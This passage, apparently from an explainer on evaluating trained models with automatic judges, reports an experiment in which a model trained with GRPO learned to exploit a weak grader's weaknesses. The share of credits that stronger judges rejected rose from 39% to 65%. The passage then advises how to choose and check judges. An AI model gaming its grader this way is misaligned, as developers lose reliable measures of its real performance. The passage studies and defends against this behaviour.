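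Training can also lead a model to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who trained a model with GRPO against a weak automatic grader that checked answers against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger judges reviewed the criteria that the grader newly credited to the model, and the share they rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. A judge that was accurate on the reference policy's answers may therefore be much less accurate on the trained policy's, so the developer needs to check it on both.

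Lamparth and colleagues advise using a judge that doesn't share the proxy's scoring instructions. Where questions have known answers, the developer can also limit the judge to checking whether responses match them. In the length-penalty experiment, a Claude model only had to decide whether each trivia answer meant the same as the recorded one, so a confident tone was unlikely to influence it. Open-ended requests have no recorded answer, so a trial run on them can be no more reliable than its judge.
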